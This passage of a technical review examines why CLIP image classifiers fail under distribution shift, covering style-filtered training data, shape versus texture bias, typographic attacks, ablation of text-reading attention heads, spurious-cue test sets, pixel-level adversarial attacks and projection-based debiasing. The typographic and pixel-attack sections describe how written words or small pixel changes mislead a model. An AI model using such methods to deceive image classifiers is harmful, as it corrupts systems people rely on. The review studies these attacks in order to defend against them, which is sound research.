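They therefore changed the training data. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. The remaining data was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million images, and they trained a new ViT-B/32 on the rest.

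Deleting close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on that set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R, which removed 5.7 million images, lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

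This doesn't show that CLIP had learned to ignore style, because the method didn't remove all sketches from the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the method removed very similar dog sketches but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could combine those sketches with photographs of dogs to recognise a drawn dog.

### Training on photographs alone

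A year later, much the same group filtered the data by style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and ran them on the same 200 million pairs, setting thresholds so that about 98% of the validation images selected for each category were correct. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

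Their rules classify a grainy or retro photograph as natural if its texture survives, so the results concern artistic media and provide almost no evidence about film grain or other photographic effects.

The classifiers also showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset, or more than 11 million images. The strict estimate for ImageNet's training set is 0.4%.

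They then trained ViT-B/32 models on sets of 57 million images with different shares of renditions. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, excluding test images that didn't clearly belong to their category.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
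| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training CLIP without renditions cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed its accuracy on photographs. Training on photographs and captions evidently doesn't make CLIP insensitive to style. Adding more photographs didn't narrow the relative gap. On most of the rendition sets, the model trained only on natural images consistently reached about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on ordinary LAION data, with training sets from 4 to 57 million images.

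A small share of renditions is enough to close most of the gap. The random sample, with an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, did almost as well as the mixture with 28%, though its many ambiguous images may also have helped. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The best ratio of renditions to photographs is unclear, because their main text gives 1:3 to 1:1 but a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1.

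One weakness is that the two datasets weren't matched for objects. DomainNet, which supplies five of the seven rendition sets, has classes such as dragons and mermaids that are much easier to draw than to photograph. Removing renditions removes most of what a model could learn about these classes, not only their style. This can't explain the whole result, because the loss also appeared on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, whose classes are all things that people photograph. The models are also small by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of photographs.

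The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 papers are compatible, although the 2024 paper says that its results directly challenge the earlier one. CLIP can classify a test sketch without having trained on close copies of it, as long as its training data includes plenty of other sketches. The 2024 results do undermine the suggestion that CLIP had generalised to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

### When style becomes evidence for the wrong class

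*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* addresses the question about cats and dogs by training small CLIP models on photographs of every class while controlling which classes also appeared as sketches. The models then classified sketches from classes that had no sketches in the training data, choosing among all of DomainNet's classes. In the table, "other styles" means images such as clip art and paintings.

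| Sketches in the training data | Photographs and sketches only (%) | Other styles added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Other classes among the possible answers | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Classes not among the possible answers | 27.1 | 36.9 |

Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes to the training data made the models slightly worse at recognising sketches of the withheld classes. The study attributes this to the models learning to treat the style as evidence for the classes they had seen drawn. If every sketch in training shows a class from a limited list, such as cat or chair, then the sketch style is a good reason to pick from that list, but it misleads the model when the sketch shows a dog and dogs aren't on the list. In terms of the margin, the style's contribution has a component along d whenever the training sketches include one class but not its rival.

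Replacing those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of unrelated classes raised accuracy by about eight points, which fits this explanation. But the replacements came from a different collection and showed different objects, so they may have been more useful for training. Counting how often the models mistook a withheld class for one they had seen drawn would be a more direct test.

This is the clearest case of style acting as a shortcut in a CLIP model, although the researchers created it on purpose. Web datasets don't divide classes so sharply into those that people draw and those that they don't, but they could have a milder imbalance. They presumably contain many more cartoon cats than cartoon dishwashers, so for a drawn dishwasher, the correct label might have a smaller margin over classes that appear in cartoons more often.

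The result was more extreme on Quickdraw, the DomainNet set of very simple doodles. Models trained on a wide range of styles classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when their training data included other doodles of the same class, but only 1.7% when it didn't. Half of the training captions named the style, which could have led the models to represent doodles separately from other pictures. When the captions never named the style, the image vectors of doodles were closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on classes with no doodles in training was still only 0.7%.

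The study traced the cause to earlier layers. It identified the neurons that mattered most for each class in each style and found that doodles shared fewer of them with the other styles. The model seems to process doodles partly through a separate pathway, which it never learned to use for the withheld classes. Ablating late style heads would probably not help in such a case, because the information about the object is already missing from their input.

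### Whether CLIP ignores style or has learned each class in each style

Training on photographs alone was not nearly enough, so CLIP does not ignore style. Its image vectors also retain a lot of information about style. One of the simplest classifiers Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried averages CLIP's vectors separately for natural, rendition and ambiguous images, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. It recognised 95% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 90% of those in ImageNet-Sketch, but only 62% of those in a more varied sample from LAION.

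CLIP does not generally have to see each class in each style during training. In the controlled experiment, accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% with photographs alone to 44.3% when the training data also included other styles and sketches of the tested classes. The best model trained without sketches of those classes achieved 17.4 points of that 24.8-point gain, so about 70% of the benefit was available from other styles and sketches of other classes. Doodles are an exception, because CLIP does seem to need training examples of each class in that style.

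An intermediate explanation fits best, in which CLIP learns from examples how objects look in a given medium and can apply much of this to objects it hasn't seen in that medium. Its vector still records the style, but mostly in directions that don't affect the choice between ordinary classes. The same study offers some support for this. It compared images of the same class in different styles using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a small number of recurring features. Adding more styles to the training data raised the proportion of important features shared with other styles by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 points for clip art. These increases are modest and don't establish that the shared features caused the gain in accuracy.

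### Texture against shape

Texture is the aspect of style most likely to favour a particular wrong class, because it is also part of what many objects look like. Researchers test this with cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. An algorithm takes the outline of one object and repaints it with the texture of another, giving, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. A model then chooses among 16 classes, and its shape bias is

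shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have a shape bias of 96%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on 1,200 such images, and the table shows the results. The last column gives the share of images for which the model named either the shape or the texture.

| Model | Shape bias (%) | Shape or texture named (%) |
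|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 21.0 | 72.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 45.4 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 22.3 | 67.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1 | 82.8 |

On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, CLIP's ViT-L/14 named the shape in about 51% of cases and the texture in about 34%. If the shape determines the correct label, texture is a shortcut on these images. But a cat made of elephant skin has no obviously correct label, and few real pictures combine shape and texture this way. A sketch, for example, usually removes the texture without replacing it with another class's.

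Learning from captions may contribute to CLIP's higher shape bias, but it can't be sufficient, because CLIP's ResNet-50 has about the same shape bias as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues suggest that captions explain the higher bias, partly because fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet's labels reduced its shape bias from 57.5% to 40.1%, while fine-tuning on the same images with CLIP's contrastive loss left it at 56.1%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides the training of an ordinary classifier on small images.

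Tu and colleagues report that CLIP models with convolutional encoders also have a significant shape bias, which seems to contradict that result. They tested the newer ConvNeXt networks as well as ResNets, so the difference may come from the choice of models. They also found that model size doesn't explain shape bias. When trained on the same 80 million LAION pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54% and the smaller ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 63%.

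Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but made the models rely more on texture. In a ViT-L/14 trained on OpenAI's data, raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels lowered shape bias from 45% to 39%. Accuracy also fell from 30% to 24% on Stylized-ImageNet, where the textures of paintings replace the usual ones. ImageNet accuracy was 88% at both resolutions, so a test on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference.

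### Whether prompts can change the balance

The wording of the prompt hardly affected zero-shot CLIP's shape bias. For ViT-L/14, it was 60.2% with the bare class name, 60.2% with "a photo of a {class}." and 61.0% with the average of 80 templates. Gavrikov and colleagues didn't test whether CLIP would respond to a prompt that asked for a shape or a texture.

In models that answer questions through a language model, asking for "the primary texture" usually moved the answers towards texture, while asking for the shape often changed little. An automated search found prompts that moved the shape bias of one of these models, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so the prompts may not work as well on new images.

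Changing the image had a much larger effect. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised shape bias to 89.5%. Cutting the image into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%. Both changes also reduced accuracy.

The steering results suggest that the image encoders preserve both cues and that the language model helps determine which one the output follows. Zero-shot CLIP has no such later stage, and a prompt can only change d, so prompts that work in a chat model may have no effect on CLIP.

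### The style heads

No published study seems to have ablated CLIP's style heads and measured accuracy on sketches, paintings or DomainNet, so their causal role is untested. Madasu and colleagues and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* both report ablations, but neither isolates the effect of style heads on such images.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It estimated how much individual attention heads contribute to vision-language models' answers. On 300 DomainNet images, which heads mattered depended on the object shown rather than on whether the image was a photograph, a sketch or clip art, which suggests that these models use much the same heads for an object in each style. But the study didn't remove any style heads, and the result may not apply to CLIP's image encoder.

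Ablating style would need more care than ablating place. Waterbirds contains both kinds of background, but nearly every image in ImageNet-Sketch has the same style. If a style head gives the same output for every sketch, mean-ablation replaces that output with an identical average and changes nothing, even if the head shifts every prediction towards "comic book". The average would have to come from photographs or from a balanced mixture of styles.

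DomainNet would suit this test because it shows the same classes in several styles. For each pair of classes, researchers could compare a style head's average share of the margin in photographs and in sketches, then replace its output on sketches with its average output on photographs. If the head causes errors, the replacement should mainly correct sketches that CLIP had assigned to classes associated with drawing. If accuracy stays the same, CLIP's errors on sketches probably come from difficulty recognising the object itself.

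## What images chosen or altered to mislead CLIP show

Researchers get test images that fool CLIP either by searching a large collection for pictures it misclassifies or by altering a picture until CLIP's prediction changes. These images can prove that a cue can change a prediction, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many of the images contain a misleading cue.

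### Written words

Text is the clearest case of a cue that overrides the object. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that adding a handwritten word to a picture could make CLIP name the word instead of the object, which they called a typographic attack. Text in web images presumably often names what the picture shows, as on a packet or a shop sign, so reading it should help an encoder match images to captions. In an attack, the word names a different class, so it no longer indicates what the picture shows.

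In *Language-Biased Image Classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) wrote each of 150 words across the centre of 274 photographs and counted how often the word changed CLIP's label for the photograph. Twelve of the words named broad categories and 138 named specific kinds of thing. When the written word was one of the labels CLIP could choose from, CLIP's label changed in 92.8% of cases for the broad categories and 74.0% for the specific ones.

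The label often changed even when the written word wasn't one of the possible answers. It changed in 41.2% of cases when the word was broad and the answers were specific, and in 28.3% when the word was specific and the answers were broad. Some of the new labels were related to the word, so CLIP probably responds partly to its meaning. Other changes may have happened only because large red letters covered part of the picture. Writing meaningless strings on the same photographs would have separated the two effects.

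People are also slower to name a picture with the wrong word on it, especially if the word and the picture are related in meaning. Lemesle and colleagues found that related and unrelated words changed CLIP's label about equally often. They infer that the image encoder represents the written word "dog" separately from a picture of a dog. If so, researchers should be able to remove CLIP's response to text without making it worse at recognising objects.

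### Tracing the attack to attention heads

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about words written in images. They trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer of five OpenCLIP models, one to identify the object and another to identify the word written over it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% by the last layer.

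To find the heads responsible, they added text to 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image fell on the text:

score(h) = sum over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

In ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all of them were in the second half of the network. The text was always at the bottom centre, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score highly. The next stage should reject most such heads, because it tests each one's effect on accuracy:

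1. Take the heads in order of score, starting with the highest, and try ablating each one along with those already chosen.
2. Skip the head if this doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
3. Otherwise keep it, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by a point or more in total, in which case stop.
4. Also stop after ten skipped heads in a row.

The method selected at most 10.1% of a model's heads. It sets their contributions to the class token to zero while the network runs, so the results include any compensation by later layers (self-repair). An ablation that removes only direct effects excludes this compensation.

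The table shows accuracy before and after the ablation. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Disentangling is a set of real photographs of objects with misleading words.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-100 with misleading words | Disentangling | ImageNet-100 without added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 → 66.8 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 → 72.2 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
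| ViT-H | 54.1 → 75.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 → 68.8 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 → 78.6 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

On ImageNet-100, the misleading words lowered these models' accuracy by 23 to 37 points, and the ablation recovered 60% to 73% of that loss. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than a point.

ViT-L had the largest losses on ordinary pictures, at 1.7 points on a set of aircraft and 1.2 on a set of foods. Aircraft often have an airline's name on the side, so some of the text that the ablated heads detected may have helped to classify them.

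Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points, and ablation raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3 points. The ablation protects only the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, which still contain information about the text. Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat their defence, arguing that nobody can optimise written words with gradients. That reason seems insufficient, since an attacker could instead try many words, fonts and positions.

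### Finding the text heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed images with class labels to choose the heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting each late head's output into many features, each active on only a few images. It then measures how similar CLIP's representations are for the images that activate each feature. A feature for mallards responds to pictures that resemble one another, whereas a feature for certain letters responds to very different pictures that share only some text. Heads whose features have unusually low similarity scores are therefore probably text heads. In these heads, the method moves all of the class token's attention from the image patches to itself.

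The table shows averages over five models. RTA-100 and PAINT are two more sets of pictures with misleading words. *Defense-Prefix* adds a learned token to the text prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

| Average accuracy (%) | No added words | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| *Defense-Prefix* | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
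| *Dyslexify*, as first reported | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| *Dyslexify*, in the later comparison | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Similarity-based ablation | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| The same, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The similarity-based ablation did best on Disentangling by a wide margin, but that set probably has only about 180 photographs, since the accuracies Hufe and colleagues report on it are all multiples of 1/180. On PAINT, the original *Dyslexify* result was best. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that their method lowers accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%. That is true of the average, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 2.9 points.

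*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows that changing only the text prompt can also help. Adding a learned token at the start of the prompt raised accuracy on real attacks from 46.8% to 63.1%, while average accuracy on ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.5%. The token changes the class vectors, and therefore the direction d along which the text heads' output affects the margin. The heads still respond to text in the image, so a defence can succeed without removing the component that carries the cue.

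The two head-level defences also ablate at least partly different heads. In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score in *Dyslexify* is in layer 6, about halfway through the network, whereas Liu and colleagues search only the last fifth of the layers. Information about text probably passes through several heads in turn, so ablating heads at either stage weakens the attack. These experiments show that the ablated heads help transmit this information, but they don't identify a unique set of text heads.

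### Why ablation may work better for text than for place

In ViT-L/14, ablating the place heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 to 25 points, about as much as ablating the text heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 with misleading words. But the text ablation works with 100 classes and lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary pictures, whereas ablating the place heads of a ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs by 3.6 points.

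One likely reason is that text heads are mostly inactive when an image contains no text. In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues found that the highest-scoring head attends more to the image when text is present and otherwise mainly to the class token. The strength of its attention to the image distinguished pictures with added words from the originals with an AUC of 0.887 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the originals that activated it contained watermarks or copyright notices.

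Ablating an inactive head changes little, and it is possible to leave the head alone until it becomes active. Liu and colleagues do this by measuring the size φ of a head's contribution to the class token. They ablate the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold chosen for each model. This reduced the loss on ordinary pictures in ViT-bigG/14 from 2.9 to 0.4 points. The same approach would be harder to use for place, because almost every photograph has a setting. A place head is active whether the setting is misleading or helpful, so the strength of its response doesn't indicate which.

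Text also helps CLIP identify objects less often than place does, because few objects in ordinary photographs have their names written on them, while many appear in settings that help to identify them. Place and object can also overlap, as with the Eiffel Tower, which is both, whereas text and object rarely do.

The methods also differ, which could explain part of the contrast. Researchers can write a word on any picture without changing the object, which makes it easy to find heads that respond to the word. *Dyslexify* then selected only heads whose removal helped. For place, Gandelsman and colleagues chose heads by reading their descriptions. Nobody seems to have used the *Dyslexify* procedure on place heads, with the same objects pasted onto different scenes and a limit on the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. If that also found heads that could be removed with little loss of accuracy,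 the problem would have been how the place heads were chosen, not place itself.

### Failures found by attributing predictions to components

Written words are easy to test because researchers already know that CLIP reads them. *From What to How* instead searches for cues that nobody has specified in advance:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits CLIP's final image vector into components from a dictionary of 30,000, with no more than 64 active for any image.
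2. For about 200 images of each ImageNet class, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the similarity with the class name. The estimate is the component's activation multiplied by the gradient of the similarity, which approximates the effect of setting the component to zero.
3. It then looks for images of other classes that match the class name almost as well as real members do.
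4. It flags a component if its contribution to such an image is more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. A person inspects the flagged cases.

Applied to ViT-B/16, this method found 232 failure cases. In 76 of them the class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Another 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where one part of the name may match a picture on its own. About two-thirds of the cases thus concern the wording of the class names. Of the rest, 57 involved spurious visual cues and 21 involved text in the image. The counts are of components flagged after a search through about a quarter of a million images, so they don't show how many of CLIP's ordinary errors have each cause.

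The study measures these failures with two versions of the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen other image. For the "spurious AUC", the other image is one of the misleading images, and for the "valid AUC", it comes from the rest of ImageNet. In an invented example, three koalas score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 for "koala", and two pictures of leaves score 0.26 and 0.22. The koala scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the spurious AUC is about 0.83. The valid AUC could still be close to 1 if most other pictures score much lower.

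The study plots both AUCs for several CLIP models and gives figures for how much the spurious AUC changes with better prompts. These prompts use the full class name and an average of three templates.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in spurious AUC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in images | 21 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
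| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Better prompts helped most with ambiguous words, since a fuller name can specify whether "crane" means the bird or the machine. They made no measurable difference to the effect of spurious visual cues. A longer name for a hummingbird evidently doesn't weaken the match between the name and the bird's usual surroundings.

Zero-shot CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers but did worse on ambiguous names and text. The comparison on ambiguous names is uneven because linear classifiers learn from labelled images and don't use the names. The comparison on visual cues may favour CLIP because the test used 50 cues known to mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the linear classifiers were also fitted to ImageNet images.

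Another experiment in the study tested colour by training a linear classifier on the image vectors of a CLIP model for skin lesions, then making the test pictures redder. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. General damage to the pictures should have lowered both, so redness must have pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma". This is good evidence that colour in CLIP's image vector can act as a shortcut once a classifier has learned to use it, but it isn't evidence about zero-shot classification, where the weights come from text. The components also come from the final vector, after the contributions of all the heads are added, so the result doesn't show that any particular colour head is responsible.

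### Images that contain the cue but not the object

The 50 known cues come from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022). Its test set has images with a cue for a class but without the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car or eucalyptus leaves without a koala. A classifier that labels the feeder image "hummingbird" must be relying on something other than the bird.

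The researchers found 322 cues in 233 classes by breaking down an ImageNet classifier's class scores into components and having people inspect the strongest ones. For 100 of these cues, they searched nine million photographs and collected 75 per cue. Two people had to agree that the object was absent from each photograph, and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had to name the class anyway. These images therefore show that the cue can be enough to cause a wrong answer, but the share a model gets wrong doesn't estimate its error rate on new photographs.

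Neuhaus and colleagues used the same kind of AUC, comparing the probabilities a model gives to these images with those it gives to real images of the class. The CLIP models they tested had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results don't apply directly to zero-shot CLIP.

| Model | Training before ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8 | 0.803 |
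| ViT-B/16 | None | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled set | 85.8 | 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.8 | 0.879 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2 | 0.912 |

The fine-tuned CLIP models did better than models trained only on ImageNet, but no better than a model pretrained on a larger labelled dataset. The comparison with linear classifiers in *From What to How* is the best evidence on zero-shot CLIP. Both results fit the view that broad training data weakens shortcuts specific to ImageNet without removing them.

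A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, one ConvNeXt-L model had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled at least 71% of the pictures without a quill as "quill". Its AUC was high because AUC depends only on how the pictures rank by confidence, and the model was usually a little more confident when a quill was present.

These errors are also hard to interpret because the object is missing. If nothing in a picture matches any of the 1,000 classes, the classifier must still choose one, and "hummingbird" may be the closest available answer for a bird feeder. Some of the mistakes that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet classifiers are easier to interpret. The classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes. The feeder affected the label more than the bee did, just as the land background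 outweighs the bird in some images of waterbirds.

### Small changes to pixels

An attacker can also change a prediction by altering every pixel slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The attacker calculates how the class margin responds to each pixel and changes each one in the direction that hurts most. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the margin can fall by approximately

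ε · Σ |∂margin / ∂pixel|

The sum can be large because a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose the margin's average sensitivity to each value is only 0.0001, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, could then lower the margin by about 0.06. That would more than cancel the 0.035 margin in the invented waterbird example.

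This shows that a model can be very sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person, but it doesn't connect the error to any particular cue, because the calculation uses every route from the pixels to the margin, including the MLPs and the heads for objects, text and place. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that maximising a class feature in an ordinary classifier produces noise with no recognisable content. Resistance to such noise is also a poor guide to robustness on natural images, since CLIP models fine-tuned to resist it did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A.

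To connect a pixel attack to place, colour or style, researchers would have to record each head's share of the margin before and after the attack. They could then restore the original outputs of the place heads alone. If the correct answer returned, the attack would have worked through those heads. But the attack might have produced a response in them that no real scene would, so researchers would still need ordinary photographs with different backgrounds to show that place causes errors in practice.

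## Whether removing a cue improves accuracy under shift

If a cue acts as a shortcut, removing it should raise accuracy on images where the cue conflicts with the class and barely lower it on the rest. Researchers have tested this by editing CLIP's image vector, its text vectors, the picture itself or the prompt. Most of these tests used Waterbirds, and most found large gains. But worst-group accuracy can also rise because an edit favours one class overall or strengthens the evidence about the bird, so a gain is evidence of a shortcut only if it comes from removing the cue.

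### Deleting a direction from the image or the text

Two methods from 2023 treat a cue as a direction in the space that images and text share. RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, asks a language model which concepts help and which mislead on a given task, and turns the answers into directions of length 1. It deletes a misleading direction u from the image vector M by replacing M with

M − ⟨M, u⟩ u

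and strengthens a helpful direction by adding the same kind of term instead of subtracting it. Chuang and colleagues edit the text vectors instead. Their method, text projection, requires the user to name the cue. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, such as a waterbird with a water background and one with a land background, and finds a matrix that moves the two text vectors closer together.

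For a single direction, it hardly matters which vector the method edits. With d as the difference between the two class vectors, deleting u from either side changes the margin, before division by the length of M, from ⟨M, d⟩ to

⟨M, d⟩ − ⟨M, u⟩⟨u, d⟩

The two versions can still give different results if the method rescales the text vectors to length 1 afterwards, because the removal may have shortened one class vector more than the other.

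It also follows from the formula that a projection can raise or lower worst-group accuracy just by tilting CLIP towards one class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u points from land scenes towards water scenes, that ⟨M, u⟩ is 0.10 for pictures with water and 0.06 for pictures with land, and that ⟨u, d⟩ is 0.5. Deleting u lowers the margin for "waterbird" by 0.050 on water and by 0.030 on land. The difference of 0.020 is the effect of the scene, which the method is meant to remove. But the margin also falls by at least 0.030 for every picture, which favours "landbird" whatever the background. Mean-ablation avoids this tilt by keeping the average of ⟨M, u⟩.

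### The comparison on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues compared both methods with Locate-Then-Correct, which reached 71% to 75% accuracy in the worst group. They also ran RoboShot without its removal step and trained three small classifiers on CLIP's image vectors using labelled Waterbirds images. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Worst group / average (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
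|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| Text projection | 68.1 / 73.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 | 18.1 / 41.9 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| RoboShot without removal | 45.6 / 69.2 | 45.2 / 71.8 | 42.8 / 64.6 |
| Trained: ordinary classifier | 35.2 / 78.5 | 62.5 / 86.3 | 56.2 / 85.2 |
| Trained: JTT | 72.3 / 87.2 | 81.6 / 90.9 | 85.7 / 91.4 |
| Trained: contrastive adapter | 83.2 / 86.9 | 83.7 / 89.3 | 87.5 / 91.3 |

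The two RoboShot rows are the most useful for judging shortcuts because they differ only in whether the method deletes the misleading directions. Deleting them raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9, 25.3 and 17.9 points. It also raised average accuracy by about seven points in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, as one would expect from removing a shortcut. In ViT-B/16 the average fell by 6.2 points, so the deletion also removed something useful or biased the model towards one class.

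Text projection did better than RoboShot in the two smaller models, but in ViT-H/14 its average was 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the class names differ mainly in the words "water" and "land", so deleting the background direction removes most of d. For example, if d had a length of 0.60 and a component of 0.57 along the deleted direction, the remainder would have a length of only 0.19, and CLIP would have to choose between the classes using only what the remainder encoded. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the good results in the smaller models.

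RoboShot's accuracy depends on which concepts the language model generates. Across three sets of generated concepts, its worst-group accuracy in ViT-H/14 averaged 59.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. On occupation recognition, RoboShot slightly increased CLIP's overall gender bias in all three models. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards kept the language model from listing gender as a misleading concept. Text projection, in which the user names the cue, reduced the bias in all three models.

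JTT and the contrastive adapter train classifiers without changing CLIP's encoder, yet both reached more than 80% worst-group accuracy in the two larger models. The image vector must therefore contain enough information to recognise most birds on mismatched backgrounds, and zero-shot CLIP fails partly because the text-derived direction d uses that information poorly. JTT reaches this accuracy by repeating the training images with conflicting backgrounds 90 or 100 times. Adding Locate-Then-Correct to JTT raised worst-group accuracy further, to between 86% and 90%.

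The ordinary classifier has no protection against the shortcut, and 95% of the birds in its training images appear on the matching background. If anything, this training should strengthen the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 44.5% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14, presumably because the classifier learned to recognise the birds better. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise even if the background has as large an effect as before.

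### Removing concepts found by a statistical decomposition

A cue may not lie along a direction that a short text describes well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, therefore look for directions in the image vectors first and name them afterwards:

1. They put the vectors of all the images in a dataset into one matrix, rescale it, and use singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions that account for most of its structure.
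2. They rotate these directions with a method called Varimax, so that each image has large coefficients on a few directions and small ones on the rest. Each rotated direction is a concept.
3. They find the text descriptions that best match each concept. For Waterbirds, these have the form "A {bird_type} with a {background_type} background."
4. They treat a concept as spurious if its best descriptions share a background but name different birds, and set its coefficient to zero in every image.

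The rotation matters because singular vectors often mix unrelated themes. In ImageNet, for example, one unrotated direction combined screws with knitwear. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the structure wasn't an accident of noise by comparing the data with randomly rotated copies. They found structure in the vectors of ImageNet photographs but not in those of white-noise images.

The table shows results for ViT-B/32. The middle column is a control, with each vector rebuilt from all 50 concepts and none removed. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and the cue is the camera's location. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the cue is whether the person wears glasses.

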